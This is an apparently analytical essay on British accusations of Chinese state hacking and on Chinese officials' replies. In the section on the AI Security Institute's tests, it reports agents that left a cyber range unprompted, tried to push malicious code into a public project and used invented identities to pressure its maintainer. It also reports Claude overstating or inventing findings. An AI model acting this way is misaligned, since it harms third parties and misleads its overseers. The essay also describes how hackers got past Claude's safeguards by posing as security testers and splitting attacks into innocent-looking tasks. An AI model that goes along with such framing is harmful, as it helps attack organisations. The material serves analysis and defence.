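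Britain has its own offensive cyber unit, the National Cyber Force, which neither Mao nor Xiao mentioned in the coverage of these remarks. It dates from 2020, when the government brought its offensive cyber capabilities under one command (Martin, 2026, *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*). On 16 November, twelve days after Mao's answer, King Charles opened its new headquarters near Samlesbury, Lancashire. *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government has committed £5 billion to the force through 2030 and that the force targets hostile states, terrorists and criminals. Its staff come from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and a defence laboratory. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, showed the king around and spoke of "high-impact cyber operations every single day".

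GCHQ is also the NCSC's parent, so the organisation whose defensive arm warned about Chinese hacking helps to staff a unit that hacks foreign targets daily. Horne came close to acknowledging this symmetry in April. SC Media's *China emerges as ‘peer competitor in cyberspace,’ UK NCSC head warns* previewed a speech in which he was to call China a "peer competitor". He meant to warn about how good China has become, but the phrase also implies that Britain competes with China as an equal.

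The National Cyber Force's budget and building don't show whether it uses AI. By the NCSC's own reasoning it probably does, or soon will, because that reasoning doesn't depend on the hackers being Chinese or Russian. The NCSC has a good reason for leaving Britain off its list, since an assessment of threats to Britain covers other people's hackers. But Chinese readers may well have taken the assessment as a survey of which governments will use AI for hacking, which would have given them a lopsided picture.

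The charge of double standards is therefore partly fair, but it does not make the forecast less probable. If anything, American and British use of AI makes Chinese use more likely. The charge does weaken any suggestion that using AI in cyber operations is disreputable in itself. British officials would have a stronger case if they objected to targets, such as the controls of a civilian power station. Britain could cite as a difference the National Cyber Force's 2023 doctrine paper, which commits the force to being accountable, precise and calibrated, but outsiders can't compare the paper with the force's operations, most of which are secret. And if the March reports about Chinese power grids were right, the United States, Britain's closest ally, was planning operations against the kind of target that Britain says China should leave alone.

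Guo and Li report that Xiao also accused a few British politicians and agencies of backing an American push to let private firms carry out cyber strikes for the state. The article names none of the politicians or agencies and cites no document, so as it stands the accusation is without evidence in Mao's sense.

### The British tests of misbehaving models

Guo and Li also cite a British case. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that agents (models that work through a task by themselves, over many steps) had misbehaved during a hacking test. Guo and Li took the story from Reuters, whose report The Jerusalem Post published as *UK AI Security Institute catches OpenAI, Anthropic breaches in model tests*. They placed it directly after the Financial Times story about the NSA, as though both showed Western countries turning AI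 into a weapon.

AISI's *Incident Report* instead describes an exercise in which the institute gave agents a security puzzle on a *cyber range*, a simulated network for testing hacking ability. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, leaving the internet open and switching off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In 10 runs, agents went outside the exercise and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

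Nobody at AISI picked those targets or told the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the puzzle appear to have no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. The staff stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing, informed the people affected and published an account that is fairly critical of the institute. The experiment was badly contained, but "weaponization" is the wrong word for it, because turning something into a weapon requires an intent to use it against someone.

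The episode does support a narrower claim, that American companies have built models that can attempt a fairly elaborate attack without anyone asking for it, and that AISI, a British government body, can run those models with the filters off. Knowing how to get the most out of a model in a test would also be useful in an attack. Nothing in the incident suggests that AISI passed such knowledge to the National Cyber Force, though a suspicious official in Beijing would not find the idea absurd.

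The tests are more useful to the NCSC than to Xiao because they weaken one possible objection to the agency's forecast, that AI isn't much help to hackers. In the official report that Guo and Li describe, AI researched its human targets, wrote malicious code and tried to talk its way past a reviewer. If a model does this by accident, a competent intelligence service could presumably get more out of one by directing it. AISI tested configurations that are not on sale, so Chinese services might not be able to obtain them. But the Global Times article still gives readers more reason to expect AI-assisted hacking, and it doesn't explain why China alone would abstain.

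### Whether Britain is holding back Chinese AI

Mao's charge about motive is the hardest of the four to test, because an agency would publish a warning whether it feared Chinese hacking or wanted a pretext. A British measure that damaged Chinese AI without making anyone safer from Chinese hackers would be better evidence of motive. One example might be a ban on British companies using a Chinese translation model on public documents, since Chinese intelligence officers would still use whatever AI they liked.

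Most of what Britain did around the time of the warning does not fit that description. The Annual Review has a chapter on Cyber Shield, a British programme to build AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks (NCSC, *Cyber Shield*, 2026). A week before the review came out, the Treasury announced £130 million for AI cyber defence as part of a package worth more than £600 million. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) quotes a minister saying, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

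A Chinese official could reasonably cite that last sentence as evidence that the government wanted to build a domestic industry as well as improve security. But "overseas" includes the United States, and American companies would probably lose more than Chinese ones if British agencies bought from British suppliers. The funding also suggests a more ordinary motive than the one Mao alleged, because agencies that protect people from a danger tend to get larger budgets when the danger looks larger, whatever its source. However, the government had announced the funding before the NCSC issued its warning, so the timing only modestly supports that explanation.

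The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, would put security duties on data centres and on companies that run other organisations' IT. It would also let ministers order regulated organisations to act against a national security threat from any country. A minister could in principle use this power to make a water company remove a Chinese AI product. Whether that counted as security or suppression would depend on what the product had access to.

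Britain does have measures that limit Chinese involvement in its AI research. The most recent came on 30 September, about a month before Mao spoke, when MI5, Britain's domestic security service, issued an espionage alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, which funds academic work. According to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), MI5 said the institute had very strong ties to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, and that its main purpose was to pay for research that "directly improves MSS technical capability for espionage". More than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to its projects, on subjects including AI, cyber security and ways of hiding messages. MI5 accepted that many had acted in good faith. Those who carried on would now risk prosecution under the National Security Act 2023,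 and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote to the heads of all British universities to make sure their staff ended any relationship with the institute.

MI5's alert about the institute is a better example for Mao than anything in the Annual Review, because it cuts off a Chinese source of funding for AI research and threatens people with prosecution. If MI5 is wrong about the institute, Britain has broken up ordinary scientific cooperation on AI because of a false accusation, which is close to what Mao described. If MI5 is right, the alert protects Britain against a foreign intelligence service, and any harm to Chinese AI is a side effect. Outsiders can't tell which is true from the published alert, because MI5 stated its conclusion about the institute's purpose but withheld the intelligence behind it. The alert also concerns only one funder, so a Chinese company with no link to that funder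 can still build a model and offer it to British customers.

An older law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, goes further. It lets ministers block deals on security grounds, and it required buyers of companies in certain fields, including AI, to notify the government in advance. In July 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. The technology lets a camera process an image on the sensor chip itself, which is useful for robots and drones. The Act covers buyers from every country, but in this case it stopped a Chinese company from acquiring British technology in a field close to AI. Britain therefore does put some obstacles in the way of Chinese AI. However, the Manchester decision came more than four years before the warning, and it left Chinese companies free to develop their own technology.

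The best basis for Beijing's suspicion is probably Britain's treatment of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In July 2020 ministers told British phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, after the NCSC reassessed the risk in light of American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply. A technical judgement from the same agency, under pressure from the same ally, ended with a leading Chinese company losing a large market. Someone who remembers this could easily see a 2026 warning about China and AI as the first step towards excluding Chinese models. Britain would reply that Huawei's equipment was inside the networks Britain was trying to protect, whereas the November 2026 warning concerned hackers outside them. That reply should convince people who have read what the NCSC said, but not those who have seen only a headline about Chinese AI.

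The contents of the warning also count against Mao's theory. An agency that wanted to frighten buyers away from Chinese AI would have talked about Chinese AI products. Horne mostly blamed British organisations, and the NCSC recommended ordinary security measures that would not reduce a Chinese AI developer's sales. A pretext is supposed to justify some action, but the NCSC did not ask its audience to do anything about Chinese AI.

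"Politicised" is a looser charge than "pretext" and easier to support. Governments weigh diplomacy as well as facts when they decide whether to accuse another state in public, when to do it and whom to name. In that sense every public accusation of hacking is political, including China's accusations against the NSA, but that doesn't make the accusations false. Britain also didn't single out China, since the NCSC's forecast covered Russia and other states too.

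### Trust between London and Beijing in 2026

Mao's last complaint was that the warning would not help mutual trust, which was already low by November. AsiaOne reports that the British government wanted better relations with Beijing for the sake of trade, and had approved plans for China to build its largest embassy in Europe in London, while British security services repeatedly warned about Chinese spying. In November 2025, MI5 told members of parliament that Chinese agents were approaching them by posing as headhunters and companies. In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies warned that Chinese spies were using online job sites to recruit people with access to sensitive information. The alert about academics followed in September and was the first that MI5 had independently published to the general public.

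This pattern does not fit well with the theory of a British campaign against Chinese AI. A government seeking Chinese trade hurts that effort each time one of its agencies accuses China of something, so ministers would presumably not want accusations made as a mere pretext. Beijing can answer that the security services have their own agenda and that ministers fail to control them. The Chinese embassy seemed to take this line over the MI5 alert, when it urged "the UK intelligence authorities" to stop spreading falsehoods and undermining academic exchange. But Jarvis had backed the alert with his letter to the universities, so at least one minister supported the agencies.

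China's replies over the year also differed in strength, and Mao's was among the mildest. After the sanctions of December 2025, Guo Jiakun said that China had protested to Britain in both Beijing and London. The embassy called the June warning about job sites "malicious slander". It described the allegations in the MI5 alert as "imaginary and purely fabricated" and lodged solemn representations. Mao expressed concern and announced no protest. The simplest explanation is that the sanctions and the MI5 alert had consequences for particular Chinese organisations, while the Annual Review's forecast had none. If Beijing had believed that the Annual Review began an effort to suppress Chinese AI, it would probably have reacted more strongly than it did to an alert about a single research funder. But spokespersons do not calibrate every answer so carefully, and Mao was replying to a reporter's question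 at the end of a long press conference.

During Xi Jinping's state visit in October 2015, Britain and China tried to build trust by agreeing not to conduct or support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying on governments or preparing to disrupt infrastructure, which are the activities now at issue, so neither side can use the Annual Review to accuse the other of breaking it.

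Whether Mao was right to blame Britain for the lack of trust depends on whether the hacking accusations are true, which her answer did not discuss. If Chinese state hackers have been breaking into British institutions for years, the damage to trust began with the break-ins, and British officials are reporting its cause when they talk about them. If the accusations are false or badly exaggerated, the officials damaged trust by making them, and China has a legitimate grievance even if there is no plot against its AI industry.

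## The record of hacking Britain attributes to China

British governments have for years accused Chinese state-linked groups of hacking British targets, and have named some of the people and companies they hold responsible. The public evidence of spying is fairly strong, and some of it comes from inside the Chinese hacking industry. There is much less public evidence that China has prepared to disrupt British infrastructure, though such preparation would be more relevant to Horne's warning than spying is.

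### From a break-in to a government

When a phone company discovers that someone has been changing the settings on one of its routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks, investigators usually start with the internet addresses from which the intruder connected. Most will belong to rented servers or other people's hacked machines, so an address alone isn't enough to identify the intruder. But attackers reuse equipment, so if the same server controlled malicious software in an earlier break-in, the same attacker may be responsible for both.

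Investigators also compare code, because programmers reuse their own work and an odd encryption routine can connect two tools that otherwise look different. But other people can copy or buy code. Several Chinese groups share a spying tool called ShadowPad, so finding it suggests China but doesn't identify the group. Attackers also plant false clues. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that the malware that crashed computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics contained forged traces of North Korean work. Britain and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack.

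Working habits are a third kind of clue. An intruder who types commands from nine to six Beijing time and stops over Chinese New Year probably works in an office in China, although Singapore, Taiwan and Perth are in the same time zone. The choice of victims may also suggest a motive. Few governments other than China's would want to know which phones British critics of Beijing use, but an impostor trying to frame China would pick the same victims.

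The secret intelligence linking a known group to a government might be an intercepted conversation or access to the hackers' own computers. Dutch journalists reported in 2018 that their country's intelligence service had broken into a network used by Russian hackers and watched them through a security camera in their building. Such evidence can settle whether a group is linked to a government, but intelligence services lose the source once the hackers learn of it.

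An example with invented numbers shows how the possibility of an impostor weakens the evidence. Investigators start with even odds that a certain Chinese group is responsible. They then find three clues (a server, some code and a pattern of working hours), each four times as likely to appear if the group did it as if someone else did. If the clues are independent, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. But if anyone able to fake one clue would have faked all three, the second and third add nothing, and the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. On the NCSC's scale, 98 per cent is "almost certain" and 80 per cent is only just "highly likely".

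Correctly linking an attack to a group does not show who, if anyone, ordered it. British statements mostly use the term "state-affiliated", which can cover an intelligence officer following instructions, a contractor filling an order, or a contractor who steals data first and looks for a buyer afterwards.

Governments withhold accusations to protect their sources, and also because an accusation can help the hackers. If the NCSC listed three water companies where it had found Chinese hackers, the hackers would learn that their access to a fourth was still secret. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that British intelligence is more guarded than the US government about naming intrusions, partly for this reason. American prosecutors tend to publish more because they have to persuade a grand jury before charging anyone.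 Several of the best public details about hacking in Britain therefore come from American documents.

### The Electoral Commission and the parliamentary emails

On 25 March 2024 British ministers made two accusations in the announcement *UK holds China state-affiliated organisations and individuals responsible for malicious cyber activity*. First, they said the NCSC had assessed that a Chinese state-affiliated entity had "highly likely" compromised the systems of the Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees British elections, between 2021 and 2022. Second, they accused APT31, a group that Britain had linked to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) in 2021, of carrying out reconnaissance that year against members of parliament, most of them prominent critics of China. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a term for skilled hackers who stay with a target for a long time.)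 Ministers said APT31 had not got into any parliamentary account.

The Commission had disclosed the breach in August 2023. Britain's data protection regulator later found that the hackers had used a known flaw in Microsoft's email server software, which the Commission had not patched, and could access the personal details of about 40 million people. These findings are good evidence of a breach but do little to identify who was responsible, because many groups were using the same flaw at the time. The public has only the NCSC's judgement to link the breach to China.

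The case against APT31 is better documented. The American Justice Department charged seven men on the same day, including both men Britain sanctioned, Zhao Guangzong and Ni Gaobin. Willkie (2024), a law firm's summary, describes nearly fourteen years of operations against critics of China, politicians and businesses. According to the indictment, the group sent emails with hidden tracking links, which reported the recipient's location, device and network when the email was opened. In 2021 it targeted 43 British parliamentary accounts. The hackers could use tracking links for "reconnaissance", learning what a later attack would have to deal with without breaking into an account.

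No court has tested the indictment, because the defendants have not stood trial. The British sanctions documents add little to it. The official reasons for the sanctions, which the Government of Jersey (2024) republished, give Zhao's date of birth and identity number but state only conclusions about both men's conduct, such as that Ni is a member of APT31 and works on behalf of the MSS. Finnish police provided some support that same week, when they said their criminal investigation had connected APT31 to a breach of the Finnish parliament in 2020 and 2021.

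Britain was also careless in stating how confident it was. Ministers called the judgement about APT31 "almost certain" in the main text of their announcement and "highly likely" in the background notes. Cyber Exchange's *UK calls out China state-affiliated actors for malicious cyber targeting* (2024) reproduces the NCSC's statement, which uses "almost certainly", so the notes are probably wrong. In the same notes, the government dropped its hedge about the Electoral Commission and stated as fact that a Chinese state-affiliated actor had broken in.

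Britain caused more serious confusion by announcing the cases together. The Guardian's *Western governments struggle to coordinate response to Chinese hacking* (2024) points out that Britain did not accuse anyone it sanctioned of the Electoral Commission breach, and quotes Jamie MacColl, a cyber security researcher at RUSI, who said the government had "conflated two separate issues". The sanctions and the detailed American evidence concerned an operation that did not get into any parliamentary accounts. Britain named no culprit for the Electoral Commission breach, which exposed the details of tens of millions of voters, and was less confident in its judgement about who was responsible.

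Beijing began its reply before the announcement. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian told a British reporter that tracing cyber attacks is "highly complex and sensitive" and requires adequate, objective evidence, a sensible standard that most investigators would accept (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on March 25, 2024*, 2024). The next day, Lin said that Britain had given China information about APT31, that China had answered with "technical clarifications" and told Britain its evidence was inadequate, and that Britain had not responded further (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on March 26, 2024*, 2024). The Chinese embassy in London called the charges "completely fabricated and malicious slanders" (BusinessLIVE, *China scolds US and UK about slanderous hacking allegations*,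 2024).

By Lin's account, Britain had privately shown Beijing some evidence about APT31. Outsiders can't judge whether it was adequate, because neither government seems to have published it. If the evidence was as poor as Lin claimed, China could embarrass Britain by publishing it, although that might also reveal something about Chinese methods. Lin did not say who else might have sent the emails or mention any British evidence about the Electoral Commission.

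### The telecoms advisory of August 2025

The next large accusation included more information that outsiders could check. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries, including Britain, issued a joint advisory, CISA, NSA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). (CISA is the American government's civilian cyber security agency.) The advisory describes Chinese state-sponsored hackers breaking into telecommunications, government, transport, hotel and military networks around the world. They concentrated on phone companies' large routers, including the backbone routers that carry traffic over long distances.

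A spy who controls such a router can copy traffic without access to anyone's phone. Phone records show who calls whom and roughly where they are, and hotel and travel records show where they stay and travel. The British government later said the aim was to let Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements worldwide.

The agencies published the internet addresses, commands, code samples and flaws that the hackers had used, so that network operators could search for the same intruders. All the flaws were already known, and Cisco, which made many of the routers, had issued a fix for one flaw in 2018. The NCSC's *UK and allies expose China-based technology companies for enabling global cyber campaign* refers to "avoidable weaknesses". According to CISA (2025), the advisory draws on investigations in several countries up to July 2025, and the activity overlaps with what security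 companies had reported about a group called Salt Typhoon. The activity had also been seen in New Zealand, according to its NCSC's *NCSC joins international partners to release guidance about Salt Typhoon activity* (2025).

A phone company can use this material to check whether the campaign reached its own routers, but not to check the roles of the three companies that the advisory named: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. According to the NSA, these firms provide cyber products and services to the MSS and the Chinese army. A company could do that without knowing about a particular intrusion. Britain accordingly linked the companies only to "some of the activities".

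The British part of the campaign became clearer only gradually. After American authorities reported breaches of their phone networks in 2024, Horne (2024), in *NCSC CEO’s speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review*, said there was "almost certainly a threat to UK data from opportunistic collection". This was an inference from how phone networks connect, since hackers inside an American carrier may pick up British calls that pass through it. By August 2025 the agencies had reported "a cluster of activity observed in the UK", quoted in SC Magazine UK's *The China Threat to UK Firms*. They did not say which British networks were involved or how far the hackers had got. Chinese officials had already dismissed the American accusations about Salt Typhoon as disinformation in 2024.

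### The contractors and the i-Soon leak

On 9 December 2025, the UK government announced sanctions on two more Chinese firms, Sichuan Anxun Information Technology (better known as i-Soon) and Integrity Technology Group (Integrity Tech). In the same announcement, *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity* (2025), the NCSC judged it "almost certain" that China's private hacking industry supports state-linked operations.

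OFSI's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2025), from the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, gives the legal reasons and is more cautious than the publicity. Ministers needed only "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the companies were involved, a much lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. The first lines of the announcement attribute attacks on more than 80 systems to the sanctioned businesses together, but the notice attributes them to i-Soon alone and does not say that any of the systems were British. It links i-Soon to Britain through i-Soon's support for other Chinese firms, which made "actual or attempted" intrusions into British public and private systems. That wording would apply even if every attempt had failed.

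The notice also accuses Integrity Tech of running a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, with more than 260,000 machines worldwide, and of supplying access to hackers who targeted British public sector systems. Hackers can use such a network to hide where an attack comes from, so an attack on a council in Kent might appear to come from a home router in Birmingham.

American agencies had described the botnet in September 2024, with the NCSC and other allies. They said Integrity Tech controlled it through internet addresses belonging to the Beijing network of China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, and that the same addresses had connected to other servers used in break-ins. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said Integrity Tech's chairman had publicly admitted gathering intelligence for Chinese security agencies. After Washington sanctioned Integrity Tech in January 2025, the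 company told the Shanghai stock exchange that the American allegations had no factual basis.

Some of the evidence about i-Soon did not come from any government. In February 2024 an unknown person posted more than 500 of the company's files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The files, which would have taken a great deal of knowledge to forge, included chat logs, contracts, product manuals and lists of targets and customers. The customers included Chinese police and intelligence bodies. Two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the leak was real and that the company and the police were investigating it. Researchers at the American security firm Palo Alto Networks also found an internet address in the chats that matched one from an earlier hacking campaign against Tibetan groups, which the Canadian research group Citizen Lab had described in 2019.

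The BBC reported that in one chat, a participant claimed to have access through a flaw in the British Foreign Office's software, and another told them to focus on a different target because a rival contractor had won the work. In another conversation, someone sent i-Soon a list of British targets that included the Treasury, Amnesty International and the think tank Chatham House. The company did not have the material but offered to work on it, and the two discussed an advance payment.

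These chats are probably the best public evidence that Chinese contractors saw British institutions as paid work. They don't show that anyone broke into the Foreign Office, since salespeople exaggerate, and they contain nothing about the Electoral Commission. But they make a general denial hard to believe, because contractors would not compete over work that nobody was buying. American prosecutors later alleged that i-Soon sometimes hacked on request, and sometimes hacked on its own initiative and then tried to sell the stolen data. If so, Beijing may not have ordered every operation that benefited its agencies.

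The leak and the British sanctions may not be fully separate evidence. The Washington Post reported that the leaked files included a spreadsheet of 80 overseas targets that i-Soon appeared to have breached, a number very close to the "over 80" networks in the British notice. British officials may have had their own evidence for each network, or they may have relied partly on the same spreadsheet.

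Guo Jiakun answered the sanctions on 10 December with a denial, a protest and a counter-accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He said American hackers had used Britain as a "springboard" to attack China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. He also said that China had given Britain information about this and that Britain should explain its role. "Springboard" presumably means that the attackers sent their traffic through machines in Britain. If so, it is weak evidence of British involvement, for the same reason that a Chinese internet address is weak evidence against Beijing. Guo did not discuss the botnet or the leaked files. The Chinese embassy called the sanctions illegal and unilateral, according to Mo (2025) in the state-run China Daily.

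Eleven months later, in their article on the Annual Review, Guo and Li cited these sanctions as an earlier example of Britain having "stoked hype" about Chinese hacking. They quoted Guo's denial but did not mention the leak, which had been public for more than two and a half years.

### What the incident counts measure

The NCSC doesn't divide its annual headline figures by country, so they don't show China's share. They also changed abruptly in 2026. The table compares the two latest reviews, using figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and Constantin.

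| | September 2024 to August 2025 | September 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| Incidents needing NCSC support | 429 | 337 |
| "Nationally significant" incidents | 204 | 80 |
| Nationally significant share of supported incidents | 48% | 24% |

Slaughter and May's *Same warnings, same threats, bigger consequences* (2025) explains that the 2025 review classed an incident as nationally significant if it caused sustained disruption to essential services or affected national security. The category could therefore include espionage as well as a ransomware attack that closed a hospital. The number of such incidents had more than doubled from 89 the year before, and fell by 61 per cent in 2026.

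Horne's own statements don't fit the fall from 204 to 80. In The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), which covers the Glasgow conference in April, Horne says the rate had held fairly steady since October. Four a week over those six months comes to about 104 incidents, already more than the 80 the NCSC counted for the whole year. Either the April figure was wrong or the NCSC counted differently in the review. A narrower definition of "nationally significant" would explain the gap, though this is a guess that the NCSC would need to confirm. If it is right, the fall would be weak evidence about whether Britain became safer.

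Horne also said in the April speech that most nationally significant incidents now came "directly or indirectly" from states, and singled out China, Russia and Iran. "Indirectly" presumably covers contractors such as i-Soon, and perhaps criminals whom a government tolerates. Horne did not say how many of the incidents came from China.

Such counts cannot measure successful spying well. If a Chinese group secretly copies a ministry's emails for three years, the incident is not counted until someone discovers it. A rise in the figures may mean more hacking or better detection.

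### The evidence on infrastructure

In the lecture at RUSI on 17 June 2026, Horne said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure "and its supporting ecosystem" in the year to May. About 75 per cent, or roughly 150, were believed to be linked to states. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) gives the period as June 2025 to May 2026, so Computer Weekly's headline about 200 attacks "in five months" was wrong about both the period and the number of state-linked attacks.

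Horne did not say how many of the roughly 150 incidents were the work of China rather than Russia, Iran or possibly others. The count includes spying, and the "supporting ecosystem" presumably includes suppliers, so a break-in at a company that makes billing software for water firms might count even if the hackers never reached the systems that control the water supply. The figure therefore supports the claim that states often target British infrastructure, but it doesn't show how much of the activity was preparation for disruption.

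Horne told the audience that the NCSC was "regularly finding and stopping breaches, before their intent becomes clear". Removing an intruder early is good defensive practice, but defenders may then never find out whether the intruder came to steal documents or to switch something off. Some of the breaches Horne had in mind when he warned of prepositioning may therefore have been ordinary espionage.

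The clearest example of prepositioning in the lecture was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign in the United States. CISA's *China State-Sponsored Cyber Threat*, a list of advisories, includes one from February 2024 that the NCSC joined its allies in issuing. In it, the American agencies assessed that Chinese hackers were seeking to position themselves to disrupt or destroy American infrastructure in a major crisis. The agencies based this partly on the choice of victims, which included energy, water and transport organisations with little intelligence value. They also found that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

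China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center replied in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group and that American agencies had invented its connection to Beijing. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged responsibility at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, where they linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The report relied on how American participants interpreted the remarks, so it suggests Chinese responsibility but is far from evidence of a confession.

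If the American assessment is right, China has been willing to prepare attacks on the infrastructure of a country it might fight over Taiwan. Britain, as America's ally, could be drawn into such a war, but it would be a less important target than American ports and bases in the Pacific. Chinese planners might still want access to British systems, or they might decide the access isn't worth the risk of discovery.

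## Evidence that Chinese state hackers already use AI

Most of the public evidence that Chinese state-linked groups use AI comes from American companies and the FBI. Some of it was a year old when Mao Ning called the British forecast speculative, and some of the best evidence appeared in the month after.

### Anthropic's case of November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude, its AI model, to break into organisations' networks. The company spent ten days investigating and closing accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed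 "a handful" of successful break-ins, and the Wall Street Journal put the number at up to four.

To get past Claude's training, which is meant to make it refuse such work, the hackers told it that they worked for security firms testing clients' defences. They also built software that divided each attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude then mapped networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried out stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. Most of the tools it ran were ordinary security-testing tools that are free to download. The hackers chose the targets and decided when Claude could go from examining a network to breaking in, whether it could use the passwords it had found to go further, and which data to take.

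Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but that share depends on what one counts. In one of the company's examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the attack, so the person accounts for between 1 and 14 per cent of the time. A second example, about copying a database, gives almost the same range. If one counted only the decisions about whom to attack and what to steal, the human share would be close to 100 per cent. The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the software, which was probably considerable.

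Claude also made mistakes that a competent human hacker would be unlikely to make. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The hackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If four of the 30 attempts succeeded, the success rate was about 13 per cent. State hackers working by hand often fail too, and Anthropic gave no success rate for them.

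Outside researchers soon questioned the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it had no indicators of compromise, technical traces like those the telecoms advisory of August 2025 had listed for defenders. Dan Tentler, of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much out of models that regularly refused everyone else's requests or gave them misleading answers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected that the report was meant to frighten politicians into regulating open-source AI out of existence.

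Anthropic's account of the false story about security testing and its admission that Claude was often wrong partly answer Tentler. Beaumont's complaint is harder to answer. The company said it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, which may have helped them but gave nobody else a way to check its claims. It also had to correct its online summary, which had claimed thousands of requests per second when the true rate was several per second. The error was large, but several requests per second is still faster than anyone can type, so the corrected rate is still evidence of automation. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed indicators for a Russian espionage operation and several criminal ones, but apparently none for the Chinese operation it also described.

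The 2025 report is weakest on who was behind the attacks, because it calls the group state-sponsored without giving reasons. Anthropic may well have had good grounds, since an AI company can read everything a hacker typed into its model. It is also an interested party, since it sells AI for cyber defence and has campaigned for tighter American limits on chip exports to China. Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that China's foreign ministry said the company had made accusations without evidence and that the Chinese government opposes hacking. The complaint about evidence, which Mao repeated against Britain a year later, is fair about who sponsored the hackers but less convincing about their use of AI, because Anthropic had their sessions on its own systems.

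### From translation to finding new flaws

Most reported uses of AI by Chinese hackers are simpler than this. In February 2024 OpenAI, working with Microsoft, closed accounts belonging to two Chinese state-linked groups. The groups had used OpenAI's models to translate technical papers, look up companies and intelligence agencies, fix errors in code and draft text that was probably meant for phishing. In October 2025 OpenAI described Chinese-language accounts that wrote phishing emails in several languages and fixed bugs in malware. It concluded that its models had made hackers faster without giving them new abilities. OpenAI linked those accounts to a group that other security researchers were already tracking and whose targets included Taiwan's chip industry and American think tanks.

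Google has seen similar use of its own model, Gemini. In late 2025 it described a suspected Chinese group using Gemini to study its targets and research phishing techniques. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers generally were becoming more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and writing malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* names the Chinese group Mustang Panda among them. The Register reported that Google had also caught APT31, the group that Britain accused over the emails to members of parliament, asking Gemini to analyse vulnerabilities and plan tests against particular American organisations. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers, and its examples included a China-linked group,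 UNC2814, that used Gemini for vulnerability research.

Google is better placed than most companies to make these links because it runs Gemini and owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. It can compare what a user asks Gemini with what an intruder does on a victim's network. But its usual term, "PRC-nexus", is vaguer than "state-sponsored" and may cover contractors as well as officials.

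Two reports from the summer of 2026 concern DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story, says that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop advanced malware. AI may not have caused the whole increase, since the groups may also have hired more people, or researchers may have looked harder for attacks.

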